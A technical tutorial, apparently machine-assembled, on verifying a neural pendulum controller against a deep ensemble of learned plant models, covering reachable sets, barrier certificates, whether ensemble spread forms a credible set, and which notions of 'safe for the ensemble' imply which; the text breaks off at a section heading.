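# Verifying a neural controller against a deep ensemble of learned plant models

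## Neural controllers, learned plant models and deep ensembles

A neural controller is a neural network that uses measurements of a physical system, called the plant, to set what the plant's motors or valves do next. Verifying the controller means proving, by calculation rather than trial runs, that the plant under its control never enters a state the engineer has declared unsafe. The proof needs a mathematical description of the plant. For many machines, nobody can derive an accurate description from physics, so engineers train a second neural network on recorded behaviour to serve as one.

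A learned plant model may be wrong. One response is to train several models separately on the same data, which gives a deep ensemble, and to look for a proof that covers all of them. How much the proof establishes about the real machine depends on how the ensemble relates to it. An inverted pendulum is a simple example of this setup.

### The pendulum and its closed loop

A rigid pole stands on a pivot, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque. Without the motor, the pole falls over. The state x is the angle θ from upright (in radians) and the angular velocity ω. The action u is the torque. The plant maps a state and an action to the state one time step later, and f denotes this map.

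For a pendulum, physics does supply a usable f. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) has this one, with Δ for the length of a time step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + Δ · ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + Δ · [ (g/L) sin θ(t) − ω(t)/(mL²) + u(t)/(mL²) ]

The sine term is gravity pulling a leaning pole further over, and the term after it acts like friction. The paper sets the mass m and the length L to 1, g to 9.8 and Δ to 0.1. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) starts a simulated pendulum at θ = 0.3 and ω = −0.9, leaning one way and swinging back. From there, a torque of −2 gives θ = 0.21 and ω = −0.72 one step later. A learned plant model replaces the two equations with a network that takes θ, ω and u as inputs and outputs the next θ and ω.

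The controller is a function π from states to actions. It can be small: the one in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) has two hidden layers of 16 units, and a squashing function at the output keeps the torque within four times mgL. Controller and plant together form the closed loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

The controller's output changes the state, and the new state is the controller's next input, so checking the controller by itself proves little about how the system behaves over time. The torque limit above holds for any weights, so a controller can respect it and still drop the pole. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, argues generally that tools that examine a network in isolation cannot establish that a control system stays safe over time.

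### Safety for K steps, and safety without a time limit

Luo and Ma count the pendulum as safe while |θ| ≤ 1.5, just short of horizontal. For a given set of starting states, an engineer can try to prove a K-step property or an unlimited one. The K-step property holds if the pendulum, started from any state in the set, stays safe at every step from 0 to K. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, K = 50 covers five seconds. The unlimited property holds if the pendulum stays safe at every step, however long it runs.

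Verifiers usually check K-step properties with reachable sets. The reachable set at step t contains every state the closed loop can be in at that step, from any allowed start. If the sets for steps 0 to K all avoid the unsafe states, the K-step property holds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing these sets exactly is intractable for neural controllers and nonlinear plants. Software therefore computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one. The paper's verifier does this by bound propagation, which takes a box of inputs to the network and computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs.

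Suppose the pendulum starts with both |θ| and |ω| at most 0.1. After one step, |θ| is at most 0.11. The software also bounds ω and stores the two ranges as a box. The box includes every pairing of angle and velocity within those ranges, even pairings that no real trajectory produces. The next step has to start from all of them, so the overestimate grows from step to step. If the overestimated set avoids the unsafe states, so does the true set, but an overlap with them is inconclusive because it may contain only states the pendulum can't reach.

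For unlimited time the engineer looks for a barrier certificate, a function h of the state whose nonnegative region excludes the unsafe states and which the closed loop cannot leave once inside. Luo and Ma list three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state;
- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- whenever h(x) ≥ 0, h is also nonnegative at the next state.

Safety follows by induction. The first state lies in the region where h ≥ 0, the third condition keeps each later state there, and the second condition means that the region contains no unsafe states. The proof requires checking only one step from each state in the region, but it establishes safety for all time.

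Finding h is the hard part. The margin to the limit, h(x) = 1.5 − |θ|, meets the first two conditions but fails the third. It has the same form as the constraint function that *VertexCBF* (2026) writes for its pendulum. At θ = 1.45 and ω = 3 the margin is 0.05, so the state counts as safe, but one step later the angle is 1.45 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.75. No torque can prevent this, because in the equations above the torque changes only the velocity during that step. Luo and Ma call such a state irrecoverable. A valid certificate must also exclude irrecoverable states, so its region is smaller than the safe set. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the controller is unsafe.

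### A proof about a learned f is a proof about the network

Both tools work on whatever f the engineer supplies. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, explicitly assume that the plant is a neural network of a standard type and that this network is known. Under that assumption, the mathematics is sound. The controller and plant model are combined into one larger network, and the proof covers K successive runs of that network, each taking the previous output as its input. The proof does not cover differences between the plant model and the real pendulum, such as those caused by a worn bearing or a sagging power supply.

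Starting from a box of states does not fix this. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) acknowledge that sensing errors, modelling errors or disturbances may make the true state deviate from the predicted one. Their planning method represents this uncertainty as a box around the initial state. The reachable set covers every start in the box, but from the first step onwards the states follow the model's equations, so a plant that moves differently at a later step can leave the set.

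The same separation exists when people write the model by hand. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) modeled a real two-wheeled inverted pendulum, certified the neural controller's stability on that model, and then ran the controller on the hardware. The certificate and the hardware trials are separate evidence, and neither implies the other.

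Learned models carry a further risk if the engineer also trained the controller in them. Training favours controllers that score well in the model, including those that do so by relying on its mistakes. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) calls this model exploitation. If the model overstates friction at large angles, training can settle on a controller that relies on friction the real pivot does not have. A proof in the same model would then succeed because of that extra friction.

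### Training a dynamics network

The data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe the task as fitting an approximation of the true transition function to such measurements from the real system. In the simplest version, the network predicts the next state, and training reduces the mean squared distance between predicted and recorded next states. Often the network predicts only the change in state. Li and colleagues use this form in their code examples, where the next state is the current state plus the network's output multiplied by the time step.

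Training constrains the network where there are data. Logs from a pendulum that never leaned beyond 0.3 radians contain no data on its behavior at 1.2 radians. The trained network still returns a prediction there, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from a prediction supported by data. This is a bigger problem in verification than in everyday use, because a proof about all states in a region must also cover the states that were never visited.

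### Making a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, described the method that most people still follow. It trains several copies of one network architecture on the same dataset. Each copy starts from different random weights, receives the data in a different random order, and is trained to completion independently of the others. They recommended five networks. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that five is still common and that adding more brings diminishing returns.

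Each network in the ensemble is called a member, and the spread at a given state and action is how much the members' predictions differ there. Ideally, members agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere.

Ensemble methods differ in whether every member trains on the same data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each member on the full dataset, whereas Chua and colleagues give each member its own resample, drawn at random with replacement and containing as many transitions as the original set. For a large dataset, such a resample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. The choice matters when the members serve as candidate plants. Members that differ only in their random initialization reflect how much the result can vary when the same training is repeated on the same data. Resampling adds some of the variation that would come from a different batch of recordings.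 Luo and Ma, who build their certificates on an ensemble, vary only the initial weights and the order of the data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues originally used deep ensembles for prediction rather than verification, averaging the members into one prediction with an error bar. Chua and colleagues come closer to what verification needs when they describe an ensemble as "a collection of plausible models" of a plant that does not change over time. Under this interpretation, each member is a complete alternative model of the pendulum, and the engineer can put the controller in a closed loop with each one.

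### Noise in the plant and ignorance of the plant

A prediction of the pendulum's next state can be wrong for two reasons. The first is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a draught may push the pole differently each time, so that the same state and torque lead to slightly different next states. The second is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. The pendulum may behave regularly, but the engineer does not know how much friction the pivot has. More recordings reduce the engineer's ignorance but do not remove the noise.

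The line between them depends on the choice of model, as Gillis and Trappenberg stress. For example, if a motor delivers less torque when warm, the effect looks like noise when the state leaves out temperature, but the network can learn it once temperature is included.

A deterministic member outputs one next state and has no way to express noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead have each member output a mean μ and a variance σ² for every predicted quantity y, and they train it to minimise

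½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A small σ² increases the second term for any given error, and a large σ² increases the first, so training pushes σ² towards the typical squared error. For an ensemble of such members, the total variance of a prediction is the average of the members' variances, which estimates noise, plus the variance of their means, which estimates model uncertainty.

Suppose five members predict the pendulum's next angular velocity as −0.70, −0.71, −0.72, −0.73 and −0.74, each with a variance of 0.0009. The means have a variance of 0.0002, so the total variance is 0.0011, most of which is noise. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance output can take arbitrary values far from the training data.

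A deterministic ensemble member predicts a single next state, so a verifier can try to prove that the system is always safe. With Gaussian noise, every state is possible at the next step, however improbable, so no proof can exclude the unsafe ones. The verifier can instead assume a bound on the disturbance and prove safety for every disturbance within it, or prove a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach, using a function B that is nonnegative everywhere, at most η on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones. If the expected value of B rises by no more than β per step, the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN). With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, that probability is at least 98% for a hundred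 steps and at least 89% for a thousand.

Luo and Ma train ensemble members that each predict a mean and a variance, then discard the variances and require h to be nonnegative at every member's predicted mean. This accounts only for epistemic uncertainty, and they call it a coarse approximation. They also state that they offer no end-to-end formal guarantee.

### The two questions, and the procedure

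A proof that covers every ensemble member applies to, say, five networks instead of one. Its relevance to the real machine depends on whether the members represent the plants that are plausible given the data, and on how much of the proof still holds if the real plant is neither one of the members nor between them.

The procedure takes these up in turn:

1. Judge the ensemble. The ideal is a credible set, meaning a set of models that contains the true one with a stated probability, given a prior and the data.
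2. Choose the claim. "Safe for the ensemble" can mean safe for each member separately, or safe even if the next state may be any weighted average of the members' predictions at every step (the one-step hull).
3. Run the proof for each member in its own closed loop.
4. If the claim calls for it, run the proof again against the worst combination of members.
5. Compare the ensemble with the real plant on fresh transitions, to see whether the real next states fall inside the hull and, when they do not, by how much they miss.
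6. Work out what still holds for a plant that leaves the hull, and state the final guarantee together with the conditions it rests on.

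## Does the spread of an ensemble form a credible set of plants?

If a credible set contained the true plant with 95% probability, and an engineer proved the controller safe on every plant in the set, the real machine would be safe with at least 95% probability. A deep ensemble resembles such a set in that its members all fit the data, but they are just the models that training produced from five random seeds, and nobody chose them for their plausibility. The differences between them may have little to do with how much uncertainty about the plant remains given the data.

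### What a credible set requires

The engineer lists hypotheses about the plant and gives each one a prior weight. The engineer then uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior weights, multiplying each prior weight by the probability of the recorded transitions under that hypothesis and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the engineer trusts the pendulum equations except for the friction coefficient, which could be 1 or 2, with equal prior weight. The pole passes upright at ω = 1 with the motor off. The equations predict ω = 0.90 one step later if the coefficient is 1 and ω = 0.80 if it is 2, with Gaussian disturbances of standard deviation 0.05 in both cases. The logged value is 0.88, which is 3.3 times as probable under a coefficient of 1, so the posterior weights are 77% for 1 and 23% for 2. The calculation needs the disturbance term because, under a deterministic model,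 any transition that differs from the prediction has probability zero.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves how many hypotheses the engineer has to keep. The paper is about safety checks on AI agents, but its hypotheses can be transition models and its data can be recorded transitions. The relevant results do not require independent data, so they suit a pendulum log, where each state depends on the one before.

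Proposition 4.2 shows that if the true hypothesis has prior weight p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior weight never falls below δp, however long the data continue. The proof uses the inverse of the posterior weight, which starts at 1/p and does not rise on average as data come in. The probability that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

Proposition 4.3 uses this to bound the probability of harm. The bound is the largest product, over all hypotheses, of a hypothesis's posterior weight and the probability of harm under it, divided by δp. This bound is often useless. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, δp is 0.01, so a hypothesis with a posterior weight of 0.08 and a 20% chance of harm gives an upper bound of 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

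Proposition 4.4 does better by discarding hypotheses. The hypotheses are ranked from highest to lowest posterior weight, and each is kept if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the kept set contains the true hypothesis at every point in time. This follows from Proposition 4.2 because the combined weight is at most 1, so a weight of at least δp always exceeds α times the combined weight.

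For example, suppose five candidate friction coefficients each have a prior weight of 0.2, and δ = 0.05. Then α must be below 0.01, say 0.009. If the posterior weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.019 and 0.001, the engineer keeps the first four coefficients and drops the last. An ordinary 95% credible set would keep only the first three, whose weights add up to 0.98. That set has at least 95% coverage on average over the prior, at one fixed time. With the larger set, whichever plant is being tested, the probability that its log ever leads the engineer to drop it is at most 5%.

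The guarantee requires p to be positive, so the true plant has to be on the list. A real pivot's friction coefficient is almost certainly none of the five, in which case p = 0 and no α qualifies. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the listed hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, so the engineer becomes increasingly confident in a wrong plant. A continuous range of coefficients does not fix this directly, because each value then has zero prior weight. Other results cover smooth families with a few parameters, but neural networks rarely meet their conditions.

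Even when the true model is among the candidates, the guarantee can be very restrictive. Bengio and colleagues tested a check of this kind on a simulated gambling task with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, where δ = 0.05 would require α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the check rejected almost every action. With large α, it allowed dangerous actions, usually because it underestimated their probability of harm.

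### Five members in the best case

The members of a deep ensemble have no probability weights, so the propositions do not apply to them. To see how good five members could still be, suppose that each is an independent draw from the correct posterior over plants and that the plant is deterministic.

If the real next angular velocity at a given state and action and the five members' predictions of it are six draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest. The real value then falls outside the members' range with probability 2/6, or one in three. Reducing that probability to 5% would take 39 members. Even then, the 5% applies to one coordinate at one state and action, whereas a proof about K steps relies on the range at every state the loop may visit.

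So the range of five members is not a 95% set even under ideal conditions. Five draws also give a poor estimate of how wide the posterior is. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from five members at roughly 35%, assuming independent Gaussian draws. If the members were posterior draws, an engineer could allow for both problems by widening the range.

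### What the seeds vary

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that the spread of an ensemble does not form a credible set, and gives one theorem for each of two kinds of training.

The collapse theorem concerns networks that are trained on many similar problems, then take a whole dataset as input and answer a query about it. In Young's construction, each problem has a hidden fair coin flip J. All the data come from region 0, where the labels are random and unrelated to J, so no amount of data reveals J. The query lies in region 1, where the label matches J with probability 0.9. A pendulum counterpart would be a log that stays within 0.3 radians of upright, from a pendulum that may or may not have a mechanical stop at 1.2 radians.

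In a faithful set of hypotheses, about half the members would predict label 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The uncertainty due to J would then be log 2 − h(0.1) = 0.3681 nats, where h is the entropy of a biased coin and nats are the unit of information for natural logarithms. But a prediction of 50% scores best on average, so good training moves every network to that prediction. By the theorem, disagreement between the networks goes to zero for any ensemble size as training improves, while the true uncertainty stays at 0.3681 nats.

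Young checked this with 8-member ensembles of small networks. Their disagreement, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members, fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed at 0.3681. If plant models behaved this way, every member would predict a blend of how a pendulum moves with a stop and without one, which matches no real pendulum.

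An engineer who trains five networks once on one log is closer to Young's other case, in which the data do not determine the model. Take a linear model with more weights than data points, and let gradient descent fit it exactly from random initial weights with standard deviation s. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that occur in the data. In all other directions, the final weights equal the initial ones. The variance of the members' predictions at an input x is therefore

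s² · ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the data. A Bayesian whose prior gives the true weights a standard deviation of τ would arrive at τ² · ‖Px‖². The two differ by a factor of (s/τ)². Here τ expresses a belief about the plant, whereas s is a software setting.

This can undermine a proof about the pendulum. Suppose a linear model predicts the change in angular velocity as w₁θ + w₂ω + w₃u, and the whole log was recorded with the motor off. Then u is always zero, so training never changes w₃ and each member keeps its random initial value. With s = 0.01, the members' predictions for the effect of a torque of −2 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The true effect is −0.2, ten standard deviations away. With s = 0.1, the same log and training would give a standard deviation of 0.2, about as large as the error. In Young's test, with 60 weights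 and 20 data points, the spread of 256-member ensembles matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and it equalled the Bayesian answer only where s equalled τ.

None of these experiments involves a dynamics model. Young used coin-flip labels, linear regression and Gaussian processes, and the theorems do not cover a nonlinear network trained on a robot's log. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two cases. The numbers therefore do not carry over to learned plant models, but the mechanism very likely does. Where the log contains no information, something else determines how far the members disagree, and usually nobody chose it with the plant in mind.

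In the coin example, more data from region 0 never reduce the uncertainty about J, while a few observations in region 1 nearly remove it. Similarly, the engineer would learn about the pendulum's stop from a few careful swings to 1.2 radians, but not from another month of recordings near upright. Young adds that in the coin example, a predictor stuck at 50% passes every calibration check, because half of the labels are 1.

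### Errors that all members share

Spread can also miss errors in regions where data are plentiful. A network's expected squared error splits into noise, variance and squared bias. Variance is how much the prediction changes across training runs, and bias is the error that remains after averaging over all runs. Spread estimates only variance. If five members predict angular velocities from −0.70 to −0.74 and the real value is −0.60, they agree to within 0.04 but are all wrong by at least 0.10.

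Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this on a one-dimensional curve that oscillates quickly at one end, where there is almost no noise. Regularization, which favours simple functions during training, led the members of a deep ensemble to smooth over the oscillations in the same way. Their spread there was therefore low, and their variance outputs were too high because training treated the shared error as noise. Similarly, the friction force on a pendulum with static friction jumps as ω passes through zero, and every member would probably smooth over the jump. A variable missing from the state, such as motor temperature, is also missing from every member.

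Adding more seeds does not reduce the bias, since each new member shares it. Jiménez and colleagues also found that a 10-member deep ensemble trained on a single dataset underestimated the variance. They had measured how much predictions vary when both the data and the seed change by training ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets. For safety-critical uses, they advise treating the spread as a lower bound on the uncertainty and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

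Separately trained networks can learn nearly the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) calls this epistemic collapse and reports it in networks that operate on graphs such as road maps and molecules. In classification, a five-member ensemble gave the test labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. In regression the gain was typically about 5%. Ensembles of ten showed the same pattern. The members still had different weights, since averaging the weights into one network generally made predictions worse.

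Vieira and colleagues trace part of this to the architecture. Graph networks tend to give neighbouring nodes similar predictions, and members that are smooth and agree at the training nodes cannot differ much between them. They derive a bound on the total variance from these two facts. In a demonstration on a simple chain of nodes, the predictions of ordinary networks differed widely between the training points, while those of deep graph networks barely differed. The bound does not apply to a standard pendulum network, which is of the ordinary kind. But the study shows that different seeds and weights are poor evidence of different plants, so an engineer should compare the members' predictions, especially at states outside the log.

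### The case for deep ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025) defend using random seeds to estimate model uncertainty in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They start with the bootstrap, which trains many networks, each on a randomly reweighted copy of the data, and measures how much they disagree. They prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, this estimate converges to the Bayesian measure of model uncertainty as the data grow. They then split the estimate into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to the random seed.

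Seeds contributed more uncertainty than reweighting the data on all four classification tasks. For each unit of uncertainty from seeds, reweighting added about 0.11 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 0.30 on ImageNet, 0.37 on news articles and 0.66 on images of skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the seed, recovered between 84% and 98% of the uncertainty from seeds and ranked the test inputs almost identically. On this evidence, ignoring variation in the data matters less than one might fear. But reweighting added the most for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images, so it may also matter more for plant models, whose logs can be small.

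The theory supports this less than it seems to. The proof assumes that the architecture can represent the true system, so it leaves out the bias that arises when it cannot. It also assumes that training finds a single best set of parameters, in which case the seed would make no difference and the seed part would be zero. The theorem therefore does not explain the seed part, which dominates in the experiments. Jain and Bates concede that correct specification and identifiable parameters look tenuous for deep networks.

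Benchmark results are the stronger argument. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in several independent comparisons. The usual explanation is that different seeds lead to distinct solutions separated by regions of high training loss, whereas many Bayesian approximations explore the neighbourhood of just one. The survey adds that calibrating the individual networks shrinks this lead.

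These benchmarks score the averaged prediction and how well the ensemble orders inputs from familiar to strange. An ensemble can do well on both even if the truth never lies among its members. Jiménez and colleagues and Jain and Bates also agree more than their titles suggest, since both find that an ensemble whose members differ only in random seed measures training randomness. They differ on how much error lies outside variance, which only measurements can determine for a given plant.

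### Spread and error on learned dynamics

Researchers usually report a rank correlation between spread and error. It is 1 if ranking the predictions by spread gives the same order as ranking them by error, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Several recent measurements come from world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, often from camera images.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.56 between spread and error across 9,400 one-step predictions on familiar data. Given one prediction from the worst quarter and one from the rest, the worse one had the higher spread 80% of the time. Spread ranked predictions less well at longer horizons. Across all horizons pooled together, the number of steps predicted the error as well as the spread did, because spread and error both grow with time.

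The spread of an ensemble is easier to trust on familiar data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared five networks trained from different seeds and found a correlation of 0.678 when the actions came from the policy for the task. Under random actions the correlation was 0.027, too small to conclude anything. This is a problem for verification because a reachable set can easily include states and actions that are rare in the log.

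A pendulum model that works on measured angles and velocities may fare better than these image-based ones. According to *Biased Dreams* (2026), disagreement is an established signal in models of directly measured states, but in models that predict an internal code it diverges from the error that accumulates over long rollouts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends tracking disagreement and coverage at each depth of a rollout rather than averaging over single steps.

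For a set of plants, though, the size of the spread matters more than whether it ranks the errors correctly. If every error is ten times the spread, the rank correlation can be perfect while the real next state always lies outside the members' range. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests a five-member ensemble for a four-legged robot, takes its title from this problem. Tangsali and colleagues measured the problem in networks that predict airflow over cars. These networks make single predictions and involve no controller, but the simulator that generated the data is deterministic, so noise cannot explain the errors.

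Their five-member ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.55, similar to that of the world models. Errors were about three times as large as the spread implied, and intervals that should have covered 95% of the true values covered 68%. Multiplying the spread by a factor fitted on held-out cars raised coverage to 95%, and it stayed there on average for other body styles. But on the least familiar body style, the pressure error rose by 35% and the spread by only 11%. A fixed factor cannot correct this mismatch because it scales the spread equally in familiar and unfamiliar cases.

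A learned model can also score well on average and still lead to unsafe behaviour. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared planning with an ensemble and with a plain learned model in a simulated navigation task. The ensemble had lower prediction error, about 0.90 against 1.47, and both passed a calibration test. Yet 36% to 40% of the ensemble's runs ended in a collision, compared with 12% to 16% for the plain model. The models differed in more than the number of networks, so ensembling may not have caused the additional collisions. Still, the results show that prediction error and calibration, averaged over a dataset, are weak evidence about the few states that determine safety.

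The measurements support using the ensemble's spread to find where the model is doubtful, at least near the data. They don't show that the range of the members' predictions contains the real next state with any known probability. The engineer has to measure that probability on fresh transitions.

### Ways to make the members differ

The engineer still has to decide how to train the ensemble, and that choice determines which alternatives to the fitted plant the later proofs will cover.

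The simplest option is to vary only the seed. Every member then learns from the full log, so none loses accuracy because data were withheld, and Jain and Bates' results suggest that this captures most of the variance. In Young's linear case, however, the scale of the initial weights sets the spread wherever data are missing. To check for this effect, an engineer can train a few ensembles at different scales and compare their spread at states outside the log. If the spread there changes with the scale, it carries little information about the plant.

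Resampling the log is most justified when the log is short. But each member then misses more than a third of the transitions, which is a problem if the log contains only a few swings to large angles. Jain and Bates avoid this by giving every transition a random positive weight. In experiments by Jiménez and colleagues, resampled ensembles still underestimated the variance. Resampling also cannot add states that were never recorded.

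Randomized prior functions address the missing data by making each member the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. Training fits the sum to the log, and the fixed networks keep the members different away from the logged data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related method, anchored ensembles, as pulling each member's weights towards its own random draw from the prior. In the linear pendulum example, the engineer would draw the initial w₃ from a distribution that expresses their beliefs about the motor. The ensemble's variance would then equal the Bayesian variance, since s = τ.

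Adding the fixed networks is the only change to the training recipe that gives a reason to treat the members as posterior draws, and Young cites earlier work by Osband and colleagues for this point. The prior is hard to choose, however. An engineer can say what torque a motor plausibly delivers, but hardly anyone can say what distribution over 10,000 network weights is plausible. In practice, the scale of the fixed networks becomes another setting to tune, ideally against transitions from a region kept out of training.

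The natural response to shared bias is to give the members different architectures. A network with sharp corners in its activation functions may capture a friction jump that a smoother one rounds off, and the truth is more likely to lie between the members' predictions when they make different mistakes. Sharing layers between members saves computation but tends to remove diversity. Gillis and Trappenberg report in their survey that BatchEnsemble, a method whose members share most of their weights, produces nearly identical functions. Varying the architectures cannot correct for an unmeasured motor temperature, because the members still learn from the same log and the same state variables.

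Physical knowledge can help more than any of these where the log has little data. The engineer writes down the pendulum equations, treats the mass, friction and motor strength as unknown, and trains a small network to learn only what the equations miss. The model then represents gravity correctly at 1.2 radians even if the log stops at 0.3. With only a few unknown numbers, the engineer can also state a meaningful prior and compute posterior weights on a fine grid, which comes close to the setting of Bengio and colleagues. The real values will still fall between grid points, so the guarantee does not hold exactly. And if the equations omit something that matters, such as play in the gearbox, every ensemble member omits it too unless the small network has data to learn it from.

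## Choosing what "safe for the ensemble" means

"Safe for the ensemble" can mean several things. The narrowest claim covers only five specific plants, the trained members themselves. The broadest covers every plant whose next state always falls within the range of the members' predictions, even if that plant doesn't resemble any single member over time. The engineer has to pick a claim before running a verifier, because a controller can provably satisfy a weak claim but fail a slightly stronger one.

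### Five claims

Let F_i(x) = f_i(x, π(x)) be the closed loop with member i in place of the plant. All m members receive the same state and action, so F_1(x), …, F_m(x) are m predictions of the same next state. Each claim has a rule for the next state x′. The claim holds if every trajectory that starts from an allowed initial state and follows the rule avoids the unsafe states, either for K steps or for all time.

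| Claim | Rule for the next state | Real plants it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | x′ = (F_1(x) + … + F_m(x)) / m | A plant identical to the average model |
| Member | x′ = F_i(x), with the same i at every step | A plant identical to one member |
| Switching | x′ = F_i(x), with any i at each step | A plant that always moves exactly as some member predicts |
| Hull | x′ = λ_1F_1(x) + … + λ_mF_m(x), with any weights at each step | A plant that always moves to a point in the one-step hull |
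| Box | min_i F_i(x)_j ≤ x′_j ≤ max_i F_i(x)_j for each coordinate j | A plant that stays within the members' range in every coordinate |

The weights λ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Control theorists call the set of all such weighted averages of finitely many models polytopic uncertainty. The engineer can also widen the box by a margin, which covers plants that fall outside the members' range by at most that margin.

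Planning methods face a similar choice. Chua and colleagues choose a robot's actions by simulating many sample trajectories through an ensemble. In one version, each trajectory keeps the same member throughout, because they assume that the true dynamics do not change over time. In another, each trajectory draws a new member at every step. A simpler baseline follows the average prediction. The choice made only a minor difference to the reward on four simulated tasks. But rewards averaged over random samples are weak evidence about the worst case. For example, if an ensemble has five members and only one ten-step sequence of them leads to a crash, a trajectory that draws members at random will follow that sequence about once in ten million attempts.

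### Which claims imply which

One claim implies another if its rule allows every trajectory that the other's rule allows. The box contains every member's prediction and is convex, meaning that it contains all weighted averages of its points, so it contains the hull. Putting all the weight on one member gives that member's prediction, so the hull rule allows every switching trajectory. Keeping the same member throughout is a special case of switching, and using equal weights at every step is a special case of the hull rule. Therefore:

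box ⇒ hull ⇒ switching ⇒ member, and hull ⇒ average.

None of these implications works in reverse. For example, the hull claim does not imply the box claim. Suppose two members predict (3, 0) and (0, 3) from every state, and a state is unsafe if its coordinates add up to more than 4. The coordinates of every point in the hull add up to 3, but the box also contains (3, 3), which is unsafe.

The average claim does not imply the member claim either. If a cart drifts left by a centimetre per step in one member and right by the same amount in the other, it stands still in the average but eventually hits a wall in both members. So verifying the averaged network establishes nothing about the members, even though it is the natural thing to do with an ensemble built for prediction.

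### A worked example

A system with two coordinates and two linear members shows that the member claim implies neither the switching claim nor the average claim. The matrices already include the controller:

A1 = [[0, 3], [0, 0]] and A2 = [[0, 0], [3, 0]]

Member 1 maps (a, b) to (3b, 0), and member 2 maps it to (0, 3a). The system starts at (1, 1), and a state is unsafe if either coordinate is above 4.

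| Step | Member 1 | Member 2 | Alternating, member 1 first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 9) | (2.25, 2.25) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (27, 0) | (3.38, 3.38) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 81) | (5.06, 5.06) |

Each member alone reaches zero in two steps and never exceeds 3, so the member claim holds for all time. Member 1 triples the second coordinate, moves the result into the first, and sets everything else to zero. Applying member 1 again gives zero, because the second coordinate is now zero. Applying member 2 instead triples the 3 in the first coordinate to 9, so the switching claim fails at step two.

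The average matrix is [[0, 1.5], [1.5, 0]], which multiplies (1, 1) by 1.5 at each step. The state passes 4 at step four, since 1.5⁴ is about 5.06. So the average claim fails too, although the average model lies halfway between two safe ones. The hull and box claims also fail, because each implies the average claim. The switching claim can hold while the hull claim fails only if the members are nonlinear or the safe set is not convex, and examples of both come later.

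*Polynomial Norms* (2017) gives the same pair of matrices with 2 in place of 3, to show that switching between two matrices can be unstable even when each is stable alone. The average matrix then swaps the coordinates, so (1, 1) stays where it is. Every other fixed mixture is also safe. With constant weights λ and 1 − λ, two steps multiply the state by 4λ(1 − λ), which is at most 1, so no coordinate ever exceeds 2. Alternating between the members still gives (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0), which is unsafe at step three. Verifying both members, their average and every other fixed mixture can therefore miss a failure that occurs when the mixture changes between steps.

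### Why an unchanging plant can act like a switching one

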